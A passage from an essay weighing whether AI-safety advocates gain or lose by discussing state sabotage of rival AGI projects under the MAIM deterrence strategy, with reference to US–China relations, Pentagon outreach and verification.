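The same beliefs can support a plea for restraint. If AGI could arrive suddenly and nobody knows how to control it, the United States and China both have a reason to slow down. But an official whose job is to protect the United States may find it easier to act on the fear of China winning, a fear that MAIM's proponents also depend on.

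*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the "Free World" win the race to AGI and avoid the existential risks facing any winner. The article takes extinction seriously, as some safety researchers wanted the military to do, but it argues for winning the race that many of them hope to stop.

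The Center for AI Safety can also be accused of serving American dominance. Krovi has said that policymakers should adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership", and the strategy includes more American chip manufacturing. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that MAIM applies to American projects as well, and that a country can lead in chips without trying to monopolise superintelligence. A Chinese reader might find this more convincing if the centre publicly accepted that China would be entitled to sabotage a reckless American project. But few American officials would welcome that statement, and the centre could lose their support by making it.

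### What the movement could gain

Discussing sabotage may help safety researchers get the attention of security officials, who are used to thinking about threats and retaliation. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk hosted by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, is some evidence of contact between the two groups. The speaker discusses how the Pentagon should prepare for AGI, refers to remarks by a member of Congress, and warns of AI-designed bioweapons and of drone attacks that could kill a country's leaders overnight. Officials can take those dangers seriously without being offered a plan for sabotage, so it is hard to know how much more attention such a plan would attract.

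A stronger reason to discuss sabotage is that if governments are likely to attack threatening AI projects anyway, a movement that refuses to talk about it will leave the planning to people who care only about beating a rival. Safety researchers could instead argue for clearer warnings, better evidence and limits on targets. They can do this as forecasters without endorsing sabotage, just as a doctor can plan for a war's casualties without supporting the war.

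The possible gain for verification is harder to judge. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. The September agreement between the United States and China is no evidence for that, because the two leaders had already agreed in May to open a channel for talks, three months before the CNAS report appeared. An advocate can also make much of the case for inspections without endorsing a threat. If a frightened rival might attack on suspicion, inspections help protect a company that has nothing to hide. That argument relies only on the forecast that a rival might attack, so a Chinese researcher could make it in Beijing as easily as an American could in Washington.
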